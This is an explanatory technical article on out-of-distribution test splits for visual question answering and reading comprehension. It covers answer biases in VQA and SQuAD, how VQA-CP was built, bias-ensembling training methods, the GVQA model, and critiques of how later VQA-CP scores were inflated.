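# Out-of-distribution splits for visual question answering and reading comprehension: VQA-CP, answer-position subsets of SQuAD, and what they can measure

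## Answer bias in benchmarks and the idea of a shifted test set

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Its nearest equivalent for text is extractive reading comprehension, in which a system marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Researchers track progress on both tasks with large datasets of questions written by crowdworkers, in which some answers are far more common than others. A model can therefore earn much of its score by learning which answers are common, with little use of the image or passage. One response is an out-of-distribution (OOD) split, which divides a dataset so that the relation between some feature of the input and the answer deliberately differs between training and test data. A model that has only learned the common answers then scores lower.

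### The two tasks and their metrics

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the original VQA dataset, described in *VQA*, from 204,721 photographs. Crowdworkers wrote three questions about each photograph, and ten other people answered each question. Nearly nine in ten of the answers are a single word, so it is practical to treat the task as classification, with the model picking from a fixed list of the most frequent answers. The list in the original experiments had a thousand answers and covered 82.67% of those people had given. Later lists have often been longer.

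A predicted answer earns full marks if at least three annotators gave it, and partial marks if fewer did:

accuracy(a) = min(n / 3, 1), where n is the number of annotators who gave answer a.

The official score differs slightly because it averages this quantity over the ten ways of leaving one annotator out, as the formula in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) shows. An answer then scores 0.3 if one annotator gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. This is a loose standard of agreement. When annotators split between "yes" and "no", both answers can earn the highest score, as *Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes, and people who could see the image scored only 83.30%.

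*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) reports that version 1.1 has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 for development and a hidden test set. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. A typical model outputs one probability distribution over start positions and another over end positions, so this task also becomes classification, over positions instead of answers.

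SQuAD has two metrics, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1 measures the word overlap between prediction and reference. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference and recall R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. If a question has several references, the highest F1 counts, and the dataset score is the average over questions. For example, if a model predicts "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is 0, while P = 1, R = 2/4 and F1 ≈ 0.67. Human answers score 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the shortfall comes from small differences like this one in where people start or end an answer.

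### Why a random split rewards guessing

Dataset builders usually split their data into training and test sets at random, so the test set has the same answer frequencies as the training set, including accidental ones. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the first VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. This is partly because the crowdworkers could see the image as they wrote the questions, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. SQuAD has a similar bias in the position of its answers. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a third of them are in the first sentence of the passage,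 in both the training and development data.

The first words of a VQA question, such as "what color is the", define its question type. The language prior is the distribution of answers given only the question or its type, and a blind model, which answers without the image, can rely only on this prior. Agrawal and colleagues tested several blind models. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, and giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54%. A recurrent network with the question as its only input scored 50.39%. Their best model, which combined such a network with image features, scored 57.75%, about seven points more. People who answered without the image scored 40.81%, roughly ten points less than the blind network, though on a different portion of the test data. The network presumably did better because it had learned in training which answers these annotators tended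 to give.

A toy case shows what a different split would do. Suppose that 70% of the "what sport" questions in a dataset have the answer "tennis". A blind model that always answers "tennis" scores 70% on a random split. If the dataset's builders pick the test questions so that only 10% of the answers are "tennis", the same model scores 10%. A model that recognises the sport scores the same on both. Real models tend to mix recognition with guessing, and then the choice of split can change their order:

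| Model | Random split (70% "tennis") | Shifted test (10% "tennis") |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "tennis" | 70% | 10% |
| Recognises the sport in half of the images, answers "tennis" for the rest | 85% | 55% |
| Recognises the sport in 80% of the images, is wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The half-guessing model scores higher than the better recogniser on the random split but trails it by 25 points on the shifted test. This arithmetic assumes that a model recognises every sport equally well. If a model is right on 95% of tennis images and 85% of all others, its accuracy would fall from 92% on the random split to 86% on the shifted test without any guessing. A small drop on a shifted test therefore does not by itself show that a model relied on a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answer on most examples in a dataset without using the ability being tested.

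### What changes and what stays the same

Write A for the answer, T for the question type and S for the part of the dataset, training or test, to which an example belongs. Under a random split,

P(A | T, S = train) ≈ P(A | T, S = test),

and under a shifted split these two distributions differ by design. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the contrast as one of statistical dependence. With random assignment S is independent of everything else. In VQA-CP, a split that sends each combination of question type and answer to either the training or the test side, S depends on both T and A.

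The right answer to a given question about a given image stays the same, and so does the source of the images. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VQA-CP, stresses that the distribution of images is unchanged and distinguishes this problem from generalising across image domains, such as from COCO photographs to webcam pictures. For text, a comparable change of domain would be from Wikipedia to news articles. A drop in score after a change of domain can have many causes, such as unfamiliar lighting or vocabulary. A drop after a shift in P(A | T) alone has fewer possible causes. The colour black looks the same in training and test images, so a model that answers from the image should still recognise it even if "white" was the usual training answer to "what color is the".

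The separation is not complete, though. If "skiing" replaces "tennis" as the usual answer to "what sport", the images for those questions will show more snow and fewer courts. The overall pool of images stays the same, but the images paired with each question type change.

### Balanced pairs in VQA v2

Before VQA-CP, Goyal and colleagues had tried to weaken the language prior in the data. They argued that balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not be enough, because questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time and those that begin "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. Instead, the answers to the same question had to vary. For each image, question and answer, they showed a crowdworker 24 similar images, found by comparing features from an image-recognition network, and asked the worker to pick one where the question still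 made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question about the chosen image. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions come with two similar images that have different answers. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

The pairing is incomplete because workers found no suitable image among the 24 for 22% of the questions ("What color is the banana?" needs a banana that is not yellow), and for about 9% the majority answer to the new image matched the old one. Even so, the entropy of the answers within question types, a measure of how evenly they spread, rose by 56%. Models had evidently relied on the old prior, since the strongest image-using model in the comparison fell from 60.36% on the original test data to 54.22% on the balanced data without retraining. It regained only about two points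 after training on a balanced set of the original size.

A blind model scored 48.21% on the original dataset and 43.01% when trained and tested on the full balanced one. The fall was modest because Goyal and colleagues balanced the training, validation and test portions in the same way, so any remaining imbalance was the same in training and testing. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the training and test distributions remain similar, and a model still benefits at test time from the priors it learned in training. Instead of weakening the prior, as balancing does, a shifted split can leave it strong in the training data and make it misleading in the test data.

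### Training against a known bias

A shifted test set can expose reliance on a prior, but training on it in the ordinary way does nothing to prevent that reliance. A remedy that recurs in work on these splits is bias ensembling. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited predictor whose only input is the suspect feature. For VQA this is the question type, one of 65. They then freeze the bias-only model and train the main model in combination with it. At test time they use the main model alone. The simplest combination is a product of experts:

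p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The vector p contains the main model's probabilities for the answers, and b contains the bias-only model's. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities of each answer and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability under p̂, and training changes only the main model's parameters.

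Suppose 90 of 100 training questions have the answer "tennis" and 10 have "skiing", and the bias-only model outputs b = (0.9, 0.1) for all of them. The main model starts undecided, with p = (0.5, 0.5). The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to p̂ = (0.9, 0.1). The loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 on a tennis image and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 on a skiing image. Each example's gradient pushes the main model's log-odds toward the correct answer by one minus the combined probability of that answer, which is 0.1 for a tennis image and 0.9 for a skiing image. Over the whole set, the pushes cancel, with 90 × 0.1 = 9 toward "tennis" and 10 × 0.9 = 9 toward "skiing". Without the bias-only model, the totals would have been 45 and 5, and the main model would have shifted toward "tennis" whatever the image showed.

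The loss can still fall, but only if the main model learns to distinguish the ten skiing images from the ninety tennis images by something other than the question type. For the combination to give "skiing" a probability of 0.9, the main model must by itself give skiing odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.988, because it has to overcome odds of 9 to 1 against skiing.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, derive the general pattern for two classes, in which the main model receives strong updates where the bias-only model is confidently wrong, ordinary ones where it is undecided, and almost none where it is confidently right. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, obtain the corresponding gradient for any number of classes. Near-zero updates shrink the effective training set, and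 Clark and colleagues report that scores on in-domain tests, which follow the training distribution, usually fall somewhat. The method also needs training examples on which the bias gives the wrong answer. When Sanh and colleagues planted an artificial clue in their training data and raised the share of examples on which it gave the right label toward 100%, the product-of-experts model's accuracy dropped as well.

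The product formula assumes that the biased feature and the rest of the input are independent once the correct answer is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in an altered version of MNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A token at the start of the second sentence usually indicated the label, and a token at the end indicated whether the first token was reliable. On test data with a random first token, a model with ordinary training scored 63.23% and one trained with the product of experts scored 71.85%, compared with 78.86% for a model trained with random tokens throughout. The product of experts had overcorrected, because when the end token marked the first token as unreliable, the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model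 would have given it a third.

Their second formula, Learned-Mixin, adjusts the weight of the bias for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The factor g(x) = softplus(w · h) depends on the main model's last hidden layer h through a learned vector w, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) keeps the factor from going negative. When g = 1, the formula reduces to the product of experts, and when g = 0, the bias-only model has no effect. In the tennis example, g = 0.5 softens b from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25), and g = 2 sharpens it to about (0.99, 0.01). On the altered MNLI data, g settled at 0 where the clue was unreliable and near 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy rose to 75.75%. Accuracy on in-domain test data, where the clue still worked, fell from 87.90% under ordinary training to 77.70%, about what one would expect of a model that had stopped using the clue.

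Training can also drive g toward 0 for every input, and the main model then learns the bias as it would without the ensemble. Clark and colleagues keep the bias term from becoming uniform by adding a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b). They had no development data with a suitable shift, so they tuned the penalty's strength on the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat.

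Both formulas also apply to SQuAD, where b is a distribution over positions in the passage. Ko and colleagues, who trained models only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, computed b from the frequencies of answer positions in the training data. In their experiments the entropy penalty made little difference, because g was already large.

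## VQA-CP: how the split was built and what it first showed

VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors) redistributes the questions of an existing VQA dataset so that no combination of question type and answer occurs in both the training and the test data. Agrawal and colleagues presented two versions in 2018 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Version 1 rearranges the original VQA dataset, and version 2, which most later work uses, rearranges VQA v2 with its balanced pairs. Neither version adds questions, images or answers.

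### Grouping and greedy assignment

The first step was to merge the official training and validation sets. The VQA project's download page lists 443,757 training and 214,354 validation questions for v2, so the merged pool has 658,111. The official test set would have added another 447,793, but its answers are not public, and the procedure requires the answer to every question.

Agrawal and colleagues then grouped the pooled questions so that each group contained all questions with the same question type and the same ground-truth answer, meaning the answer that most of the ten annotators gave. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if the answer to both is "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

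A greedy algorithm, one that takes the best option at each step and never revisits it, assigned whole groups to the training or test side:

1. Put the next unassigned group in the test set.
2. Add the words of its question type and answer to a list of words that occur in the test set but not yet in the training set.
3. Find the unassigned group that contains the most words on this list, put it in the training set, and cross those words off.
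4. Repeat until the test set has about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups in the training set.

An invented pool of 300 questions in eight groups shows how this works. In this example, words such as "what", "is" and "the" don't count, and ties go to the earlier group.

| Group | Question type | Answer | Questions | Final side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | what color is the | black | 40 | test |
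| B | what sport is | skiing | 30 | test |
| C | what color are the | black | 20 | training |
| D | what sport is | tennis | 60 | training |
| E | how many | 3 | 30 | test |
| F | how many | 2 | 50 | training |
| G | what color is the | white | 50 | training |
| H | what is the man | skiing | 20 | training |

The algorithm puts group A in the test set and adds "color" and "black" to the list. Group C contains both words, so it goes to the training set and the list is empty again. Next, B goes to the test set, which adds "sport" and "skiing" to the list. Group D contains "sport" and group H contains "skiing". D comes first, so it goes to the training set, and "skiing" stays on the list. C and D are already assigned, so E is the next group to enter the test set, and "many" and "3" join the list. Group F contains "many" and goes to the training set. The test set now has 100 of the 300 questions,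 so the algorithm stops and puts the remaining groups, G and H, in the training set.

In the training data, the answer to every "what color is the" question is "white", and in the test data it is always "black". The usual sport changes from tennis in training to skiing in test, and the usual number from 2 to 3. A model that gives the most common training answer for each question type gets every test question wrong. Which groups go to which set depends heavily on the order of the list. If G had come first, G, with "white", would have gone to the test set and A, with "black", to the training set.

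The real splits show the same pattern. "Tennis" is the most frequent training answer to "what sport" questions in both versions, while the most frequent test answer is "skiing" in v1 and "baseball" in v2. Because each group goes entirely into training or test, answers that are common in one set are rare or absent in the other. The two answer distributions are therefore nearly inverse, and later methods exploited this.

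### Word coverage, images and size

The third step of the algorithm keeps the training and test vocabularies similar. In the example, "black" occurs in the training data through group C and "skiing" through group H, but "3" does not occur. A model that picks from a list of training answers could never answer "3", however well it counted, and its failure would have nothing to do with priors. Such cases are rare in the real splits. Excluding stop words such as "is" and "the", the v2 training questions contain 99.01% of the distinct words in the test questions (98.04% for v1), and the thousand most frequent training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers (95.07% for v1). A classifier with a thousand-answer list therefore cannot give the expected answer to roughly 4% of the v2 test questions, which is small compared with the drops in accuracy that the split produced.

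However, coverage only means that a word occurs somewhere in the training data. Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), in *C-VQA*, had already built a split with nearly the same greedy procedure, but with groups based on the content words of the whole question instead of its type. For questions beginning "what room is", the training answers included "kitchen" and "bedroom", while the correct test answers included "living room", which occurred in the training data as an answer to "Which room is this?". Even so, three of the five models they tested lost 33 to 41 points on the "what room is" questions, often because the models answered "kitchen" or another room that had appeared with that wording in training.

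The algorithm ignores the images, so unfamiliar photographs cannot be the main cause of a drop. Many photographs appear in both sets, because each has several questions, which can belong to different groups. The v1 training set has about 118,000 images and the test set about 87,000, from a pool of 123,287, so about 82,000 must be in both. The overlap could make the test easier. The C-VQA paper checked this by dividing the original data at random by question, so that images could recur, and found that a model's accuracy rose by only about 1%.

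| Version | Training questions | Test questions | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | about 245,000 | about 125,000 | about 118,000 | about 87,000 |
| VQA-CP v2 | about 438,000 | about 220,000 | about 121,000 | about 98,000 |

Some later papers give other sizes. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) puts the v2 training set at 245,000 questions, which is the v1 figure. With 220,000 test questions, that would leave about 193,000 questions of the merged pool unaccounted for. The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) lists 245,500 training and 125,500 test questions for VQA-CP, which fits only v1. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (Kil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the correct v2 figures of 438,000 training and 220,000 test questions. Neither version has a validation set.

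### The first scores

Agrawal and colleagues trained six existing models on the VQA-CP training sets and compared their test scores with those of the same models trained and tested on the ordinary VQA datasets. Each comparison requires training two copies of the model because the VQA-CP v2 training set contains questions from the VQA v2 validation set, as *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) points out.

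Two of the six are blind models: the question-type prior, which always gives the type's most common training answer, and a recurrent network of the LSTM (long short-term memory) kind, which reads the whole question. A third model adds image features to this LSTM. The other three have more elaborate ways of using the image:

- Neural Module Networks (NMN) parse the question and assemble a network from small modules with specific jobs, such as finding a dog or counting dogs.
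- Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) use the question to weight the regions of the image, and then repeat this with the result.
- Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB), which won the 2016 VQA Challenge on real images, has a richer way of combining question and image features, along with attention over image regions.

The table gives accuracy in percent on VQA v2, followed by accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

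| Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type prior | 32.06 → 8.76 | 64.42 → 19.36 | 26.95 → 11.70 | 8.76 → 2.39 |
| Blind LSTM | 43.01 → 15.95 | 67.95 → 35.09 | 30.97 → 11.63 | 27.20 → 7.11 |
| LSTM with image features | 51.61 → 19.73 | 73.06 → 34.25 | 34.41 → 11.39 | 39.85 → 14.41 |
| NMN | 51.62 → 27.47 | 73.38 → 38.94 | 33.23 → 11.92 | 39.93 → 25.72 |
| SAN | 52.02 → 24.96 | 68.89 → 38.35 | 34.55 → 11.14 | 43.80 → 21.74 |
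| MCB | 59.71 → 36.33 | 77.91 → 41.01 | 37.47 → 11.96 | 51.76 → 40.57 |

All the models lost between 23 and 32 points overall. The LSTM with image features lost the most. Agrawal and colleagues tentatively attributed this to its weaker visual processing, since it has no attention over the image.

A small part of the loss comes from a change in the mix of questions. The overall scores are weighted averages of the three columns to their right, so we can work out the weights. Yes/no questions, the easiest kind, make up about 38% of the VQA v2 validation set but only about 29% of the VQA-CP v2 test set. If MCB had kept its VQA v2 accuracy on each kind of question, its overall score would still have fallen by about 2.5 points. The remaining 21 points come from lower accuracy within the three kinds.

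On yes/no questions, every model scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A question type such as "is there a" has only two large groups, one for each answer. If the split puts one group in training and the other in test, all the training questions of that type have one answer and all the test questions have the other. In v1, the answer to "is there a" questions was usually "no" in training and "yes" in test, and every model's accuracy on them fell by about 70%. A model that had learned nothing about the type would have done better, so the prior learned in training lowered the models' accuracy.

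On the number questions in VQA-CP v2, models given the image scored almost the same as models without it. All six scored between 11% and 12%, and SAN was slightly below the question-type prior. Even on VQA v2, the best model scored only about ten points above the prior's 26.95% on these questions, so there was apparently little counting ability for the split to reveal.

The models differ most on the "other" questions, which ask about things such as colours, objects and sports. MCB's accuracy on these questions fell from 51.76% on the original split to 40.57% on VQA-CP, where the blind LSTM scored 7.11%. MCB's answers must have depended largely on the image, so the overall drop does not show that the tested models ignored the images. The same model could use the image for one kind of question and rely heavily on the training prior for another.

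### Why the prior baseline stays above zero

The question-type prior answers each test question with the most common training answer for its question type. By construction, that answer is never the ground truth, but the prior still scores 8.76% because, as Agrawal and colleagues explain, annotators disagree. The grouping uses only the most frequent of the ten annotators' answers, while the accuracy formula also gives credit for the others. For example, if six annotators answer "yes" to "Is there a shadow?" and four answer "no", the question belongs to the "yes" group, which may be in the test set, but a model that answers "no" still gets full marks.

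Such splits are most common where only two answers are plausible, so the prior scores 19.36% on yes/no questions but 2.39% on "other" questions, where dissenting answers are spread over many words. The blind LSTM scores higher overall, at 15.95%, presumably because it uses the rest of the question and can apply what it learned from similar questions of another type. In the invented example, group C would let it do this for "black".

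### Why NMN overtook SAN

On VQA v2, SAN was 0.4 points ahead of NMN, and on VQA-CP v2 it was 2.5 points behind. The order changed in the same way on v1. Agrawal and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it, but the earlier C-VQA experiments suggest a reason. They used the original VQA data, as VQA-CP v1 does, so it is possible to compare the scores directly:

| Model | VQA v1 | C-VQA | VQA-CP v1 |
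|---|---|---|---|
| NMN | 54.83 | 49.05 | 29.64 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 45.25 | 26.88 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 54.15 | 34.39 |

NMN's accuracy fell 5.8 points on C-VQA, the smallest drop of the five models tested, while SAN's fell 10.6. SAN adds its encoding of the question to the image features and passes the sum to the layer that picks the answer, so that layer can learn direct links from the wording to the answer. In NMN, the question also determines which modules the network contains, and these modules have to find something in the image. This probably leaves less of the answer to the wording alone. It does not remove the prior, because NMN also has an LSTM that encodes the question and adds the result to the modules' output. Agrawal and colleagues suspect this LSTM is why NMN's accuracy fell at all.

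The evidence for this explanation is limited. MCB has no modules, yet its accuracy fell slightly less than NMN's on VQA-CP v2 (23.4 points against 24.2). Scores also depend on the random seed used to make the split. Agrawal and colleagues made three more VQA-CP v2 splits with different seeds, and SAN's score ranged from 22.69% to 26.07% across the four splits. NMN's 27.47% is above that range, but it comes from a single split and might vary as much.

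The table also shows that the size of the drop depends on how the groups are defined. Models lost 6 to 11 points on C-VQA, which keeps question–answer pairs apart but leaves the answer distribution within each question type much closer to the original. VQA-CP v1 uses the same pool of questions but shifts that distribution, and the models lost 25 to 29 points. The C-VQA paper described the answer distributions of its training and test sets as significantly different, but the later VQA-CP paper says that they do not change much, which fits the scores better. The scores also support the claim that the models depended on the prior for each question type, since novel question–answer pairs alone lowered accuracy far less.

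### GVQA: separating recognition from plausible answers

Along with the split, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a model designed to do well on it, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA). They reasoned that a question specifies both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer would make sense. For example, "What color is the plate?" directs attention to the plate and calls for a color. An ordinary model learns both from the same examples and can learn to associate "plate" with "white". GVQA uses separate components for the two tasks.

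A question classifier first separates yes/no questions from the rest, with over 99% accuracy. Other questions then go through three components:

- The visual concept classifier finds the relevant part of the image and reports what is there, for example "plate", "red" and "round". It uses SAN's attention mechanism and about 2,000 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each concept. Before it receives the question, a simple rule deletes the words of the question type, so it has no direct way to learn which answers are common for the type.
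- The answer cluster predictor reads the whole question and picks one of 50 clusters of similar answers, such as colours or sports. It does not see the image.
- The answer predictor combines the two outputs and selects a recognised concept that belongs to the right cluster, here "red".

For yes/no questions, GVQA uses a grammatical rule to extract a concept from the question, such as "green" from "Is the cone green?". A verifier then checks whether the visual concept classifier has found that concept in the image. The model therefore answers by checking for the concept instead of choosing between two words with a strong prior.

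GVQA scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1, 12.35 points more than SAN, and 31.30% on v2, 6.34 points more. The breakdown for v2 shows where the difference arose:

| Test set | Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| VQA-CP v2 | GVQA | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 |
| VQA v2 | SAN | 52.02 | 68.89 | 34.55 | 43.80 |
| VQA v2 | GVQA | 48.24 | 72.03 | 31.17 | 34.65 |

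Using the weights above, yes/no questions account for about 5.7 points of GVQA's 6.3-point gain over SAN on VQA-CP v2. On "other" questions, where GVQA separates recognition from plausible answers, it was only 0.4 points ahead of SAN and far behind MCB's 40.57%. MCB also had a higher overall score than GVQA on v2, though not on v1.

Experiments on v1 that replaced parts of the model support the same conclusion. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the rule that extracts a concept from yes/no questions with an LSTM, accuracy on these questions fell from 64.72% to 35.96%, about the same as SAN's. Passing the full question to the visual concept classifier, with the type words left in, lowered overall accuracy by 5.68 points. Replacing the answer cluster predictor, which is supposed to identify plausible answers, with an LSTM made almost no difference to the score. The predictor thus contributed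 little to the gain, although it makes the model's errors easier to trace. For one test image, GVQA recognised pasta, but the cluster predictor had chosen vegetables, so the answer was "carrots". On v2, the predictor's first choice of cluster was right only 51.33% of the time.

GVQA's advantage over SAN held across the four v2 splits made with different random seeds, ranging from 4.8 to 11.1 points and averaging 7.14. Together, the test sets of these splits include 84% of the dataset.

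SAN scored higher than GVQA on the ordinary datasets, with 55.86% against 51.12% on VQA v1 and 52.02% against 48.24% on VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues expected this, since SAN can benefit from priors that are the same in training and testing. That probably explains part of the gap, which is smaller on v2, where the priors are weaker. But errors in GVQA's chain of components would also lower its score. GVQA was 9 points behind on "other" questions in VQA v2. If lost priors were the only reason, we would expect it to be clearly ahead on the same type of question in VQA-CP, where those priors lead to wrong answers, but it was not.

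The two models also make different mistakes. Always picking the better of their two answers would score 61.96% on VQA v2, compared with 56.68% for two SANs trained from different starting points. Multiplying their confidences scored 52.96%, half a point more than doing the same with two SANs.

### How far the conclusions reach

The 2018 results are good evidence that the tested models had learned the answer distribution of each question type and relied on it for much of their accuracy on the ordinary splits. Every model lost accuracy on both versions of the dataset, even though the images were familiar and almost all of the vocabulary was too. Newer models had the same weakness. Gokhale and colleagues report 63.48% accuracy on VQA v2 and 39.74% on VQA-CP v2 for UpDn, a 2018 model that attends to detected objects and became the usual starting point for work on the split.

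It is less clear how much of the loss came from neglecting the image. The procedure moves whole groups, so if the group of "what color is the" questions with the answer "black" is in the test set, a model sees none of them in training. It could look at the right object, recognise black, and still fail to give an answer it has never seen for that wording. A split can shift the prior without separating the groups completely. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025) describes two medical datasets, modelled on VQA-CP, in which examples with the most frequent answer for each question type are divided 39 to 1 between training and test data, and those with the second most frequent answer 1 to 39. Both answers therefore appear on each side, and a model has at least a few training examples of the rarer one.

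The procedure also does not distinguish true regularities in the world from accidents of data collection. Kil and colleagues note that the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" changes from "yellow" in the VQA-CP v2 training set to "green" in the test set. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so it is sensible for a model to answer "yellow" when the picture is unclear. Agrawal and colleagues accept this point and suggest that future models should rely on such knowledge when they are unsure of what they see, but a test set without the usual answers does not reward doing so.

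A drop on VQA-CP is easier to interpret than a high score. The 2018 experiments compared models designed without knowledge of the split, and for such models a large loss indicates reliance on the prior. Later designers knew about the split. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) lists two methods from 2025 that raise UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.94% to between 61% and 62%, but the overall score alone does not show whether the additional correct answers came from the image.

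## How VQA-CP scores rose without better use of the image

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2 in 2018, and by the end of 2019 the best version of Learned-Mixin had reached 52%. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Damien Teney and colleagues traced much of the improvement to three research practices that defeat the purpose of a shifted test set. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

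### Three practices that inflate the scores

Most of the methods depend on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues built the split. The methods' designers knew that the most common training answer to each type of question would be wrong at test time, so they reduced the question's influence on the answer, and some gave the model the question type directly. One method used the same type labels that Agrawal and colleagues had used to divide the questions between the training and test sets. Such a method can do well on VQA-CP and still fail on data whose bias comes from something other than the question, such as the images.

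VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers also chose their hyperparameters and stopping points by test score. This is bad practice with any dataset, but it does more harm here because an OOD test is meant to simulate an unknown test distribution, and the settings that suit a shifted distribution can differ greatly from those that suit the training data. A random sample of training questions is an imperfect substitute for a validation set because it does not contain the shift, though a few researchers found such a sample adequate for tuning or early stopping.

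Researchers who checked in-domain accuracy usually retrained their method on VQA v2 and tested it there. That score is for a second model, which learned from a different distribution of answers than the model tested on VQA-CP.

### What a guesser gains from the inverse prior

Suppose 80% of the training answers to one type of yes/no question are "yes", but only 20% of the test answers are. An inverse prior gives each answer a probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no", which rescale to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A guesser who samples from this distribution is right on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the test questions. The table compares this with three other ways of guessing.

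| Rule | In-domain questions (80% "yes") | Test questions (20% "yes") |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the training prior | 68% | 32% |
| Sample from the inverse prior | 32% | 68% |
| Always give the common training answer | 80% | 20% |
| Always give the rarer training answer | 20% | 80% |

More generally, if "yes" makes up a share p of the training answers and 1 − p of the test answers, the four rules score 2p(1 − p), p² + (1 − p)², 1 − p and p on the test set, all without using the image. The stronger the bias in the training data, the more a guesser gains by reversing it.

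With more than two answers, the inverse prior gives rare answers so much weight that they dominate the rest. An answer that occurs once in a thousand training questions gets a weight of 1,000. Teney and colleagues therefore dropped all answers below a frequency threshold, which left "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 others. On number questions, their guesser chooses among only three answers, which helps it considerably. On "other" questions, it spreads its guesses over hundreds of rare answers and is almost never right.

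On the real VQA-CP v2 test set, sampling from the inverse prior scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions. Both scores were higher than those of every published method in the comparison.

### Why the training data contain both answers

Sampling answers to yes/no questions from the training prior scored only 70.10% on questions held out from the VQA-CP training set. It would be right almost every time if each yes/no question type had a single answer in the training data, as one might expect given that VQA-CP never divides a group between training and test. The supplement to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* plots the answers for every question type but does not explain why the skew is so mild.

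The sizes of the two sets suggest an explanation, which is that many question types have both "yes" and "no" answers in the training set. If yes/no questions make up about 38% of the merged pool, as they do in the VQA v2 validation set, there are roughly 250,000 of them. Only about 64,000 are in the test set. "Yes" and "no" are fairly balanced in VQA v2, so if every type had sent one answer to each set, we would expect about 125,000 in the test set, unless it mostly received the smaller group of each type. The algorithm can put both answers in the training set because all groups left over at the end go there.

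A rough calculation is consistent with this. The training set should contain about 64,000 questions of the same types as the 64,000 test questions, or about a third of its 186,000 yes/no questions. On that third, the training prior should score about 83.25%, as the inverse prior does on the test set. On the rest, it should score about 65.55%, as it did on VQA v2, where both answers are common. The weighted average is 71.6%, close to the observed 70.10%.

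The inverse-prior guesser succeeds even though it only gives answers that occur with the same question type in training. If the shifted types had only one training answer, it would repeat that answer and fail. The second answer probably comes from annotators who disagreed with the others, since Teney and colleagues represent the correct answer as a set of scores for all candidate answers. They also assigned question types by matching the first words of each question, and mismatches with the original labels may have added a few more answers to each type.

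### Simple baselines on held-out and test questions

Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set and scored each baseline on both these questions and the test set, to measure how much in-domain accuracy is lost when test accuracy rises. The baselines were the two guessers, UpDn, and two modified versions of UpDn.

The first modification leaves the model's scoring unchanged but masks the highest-scoring answer, so the model outputs the second-highest instead. For a yes/no question, this usually swaps "yes" and "no".

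The other modification, a random-image regularizer, trains the model on each question twice, once with its own image and once with an image from another question. For the mismatched pair, the loss includes a penalty, weighted by λ, equal to the probability the model gives the correct answer. The penalty is meant to discourage answers for which the image provides no evidence, but it also teaches the model to reverse the prior. With a random image, the model can rely only on the question. If it gives "yes" a probability of s in the 80/20 example, its average penalty is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s, which is smallest at s = 0. The penalty alone would make the model always prefer the rarer answer, but the ordinary loss on matched pairs counteracts this.

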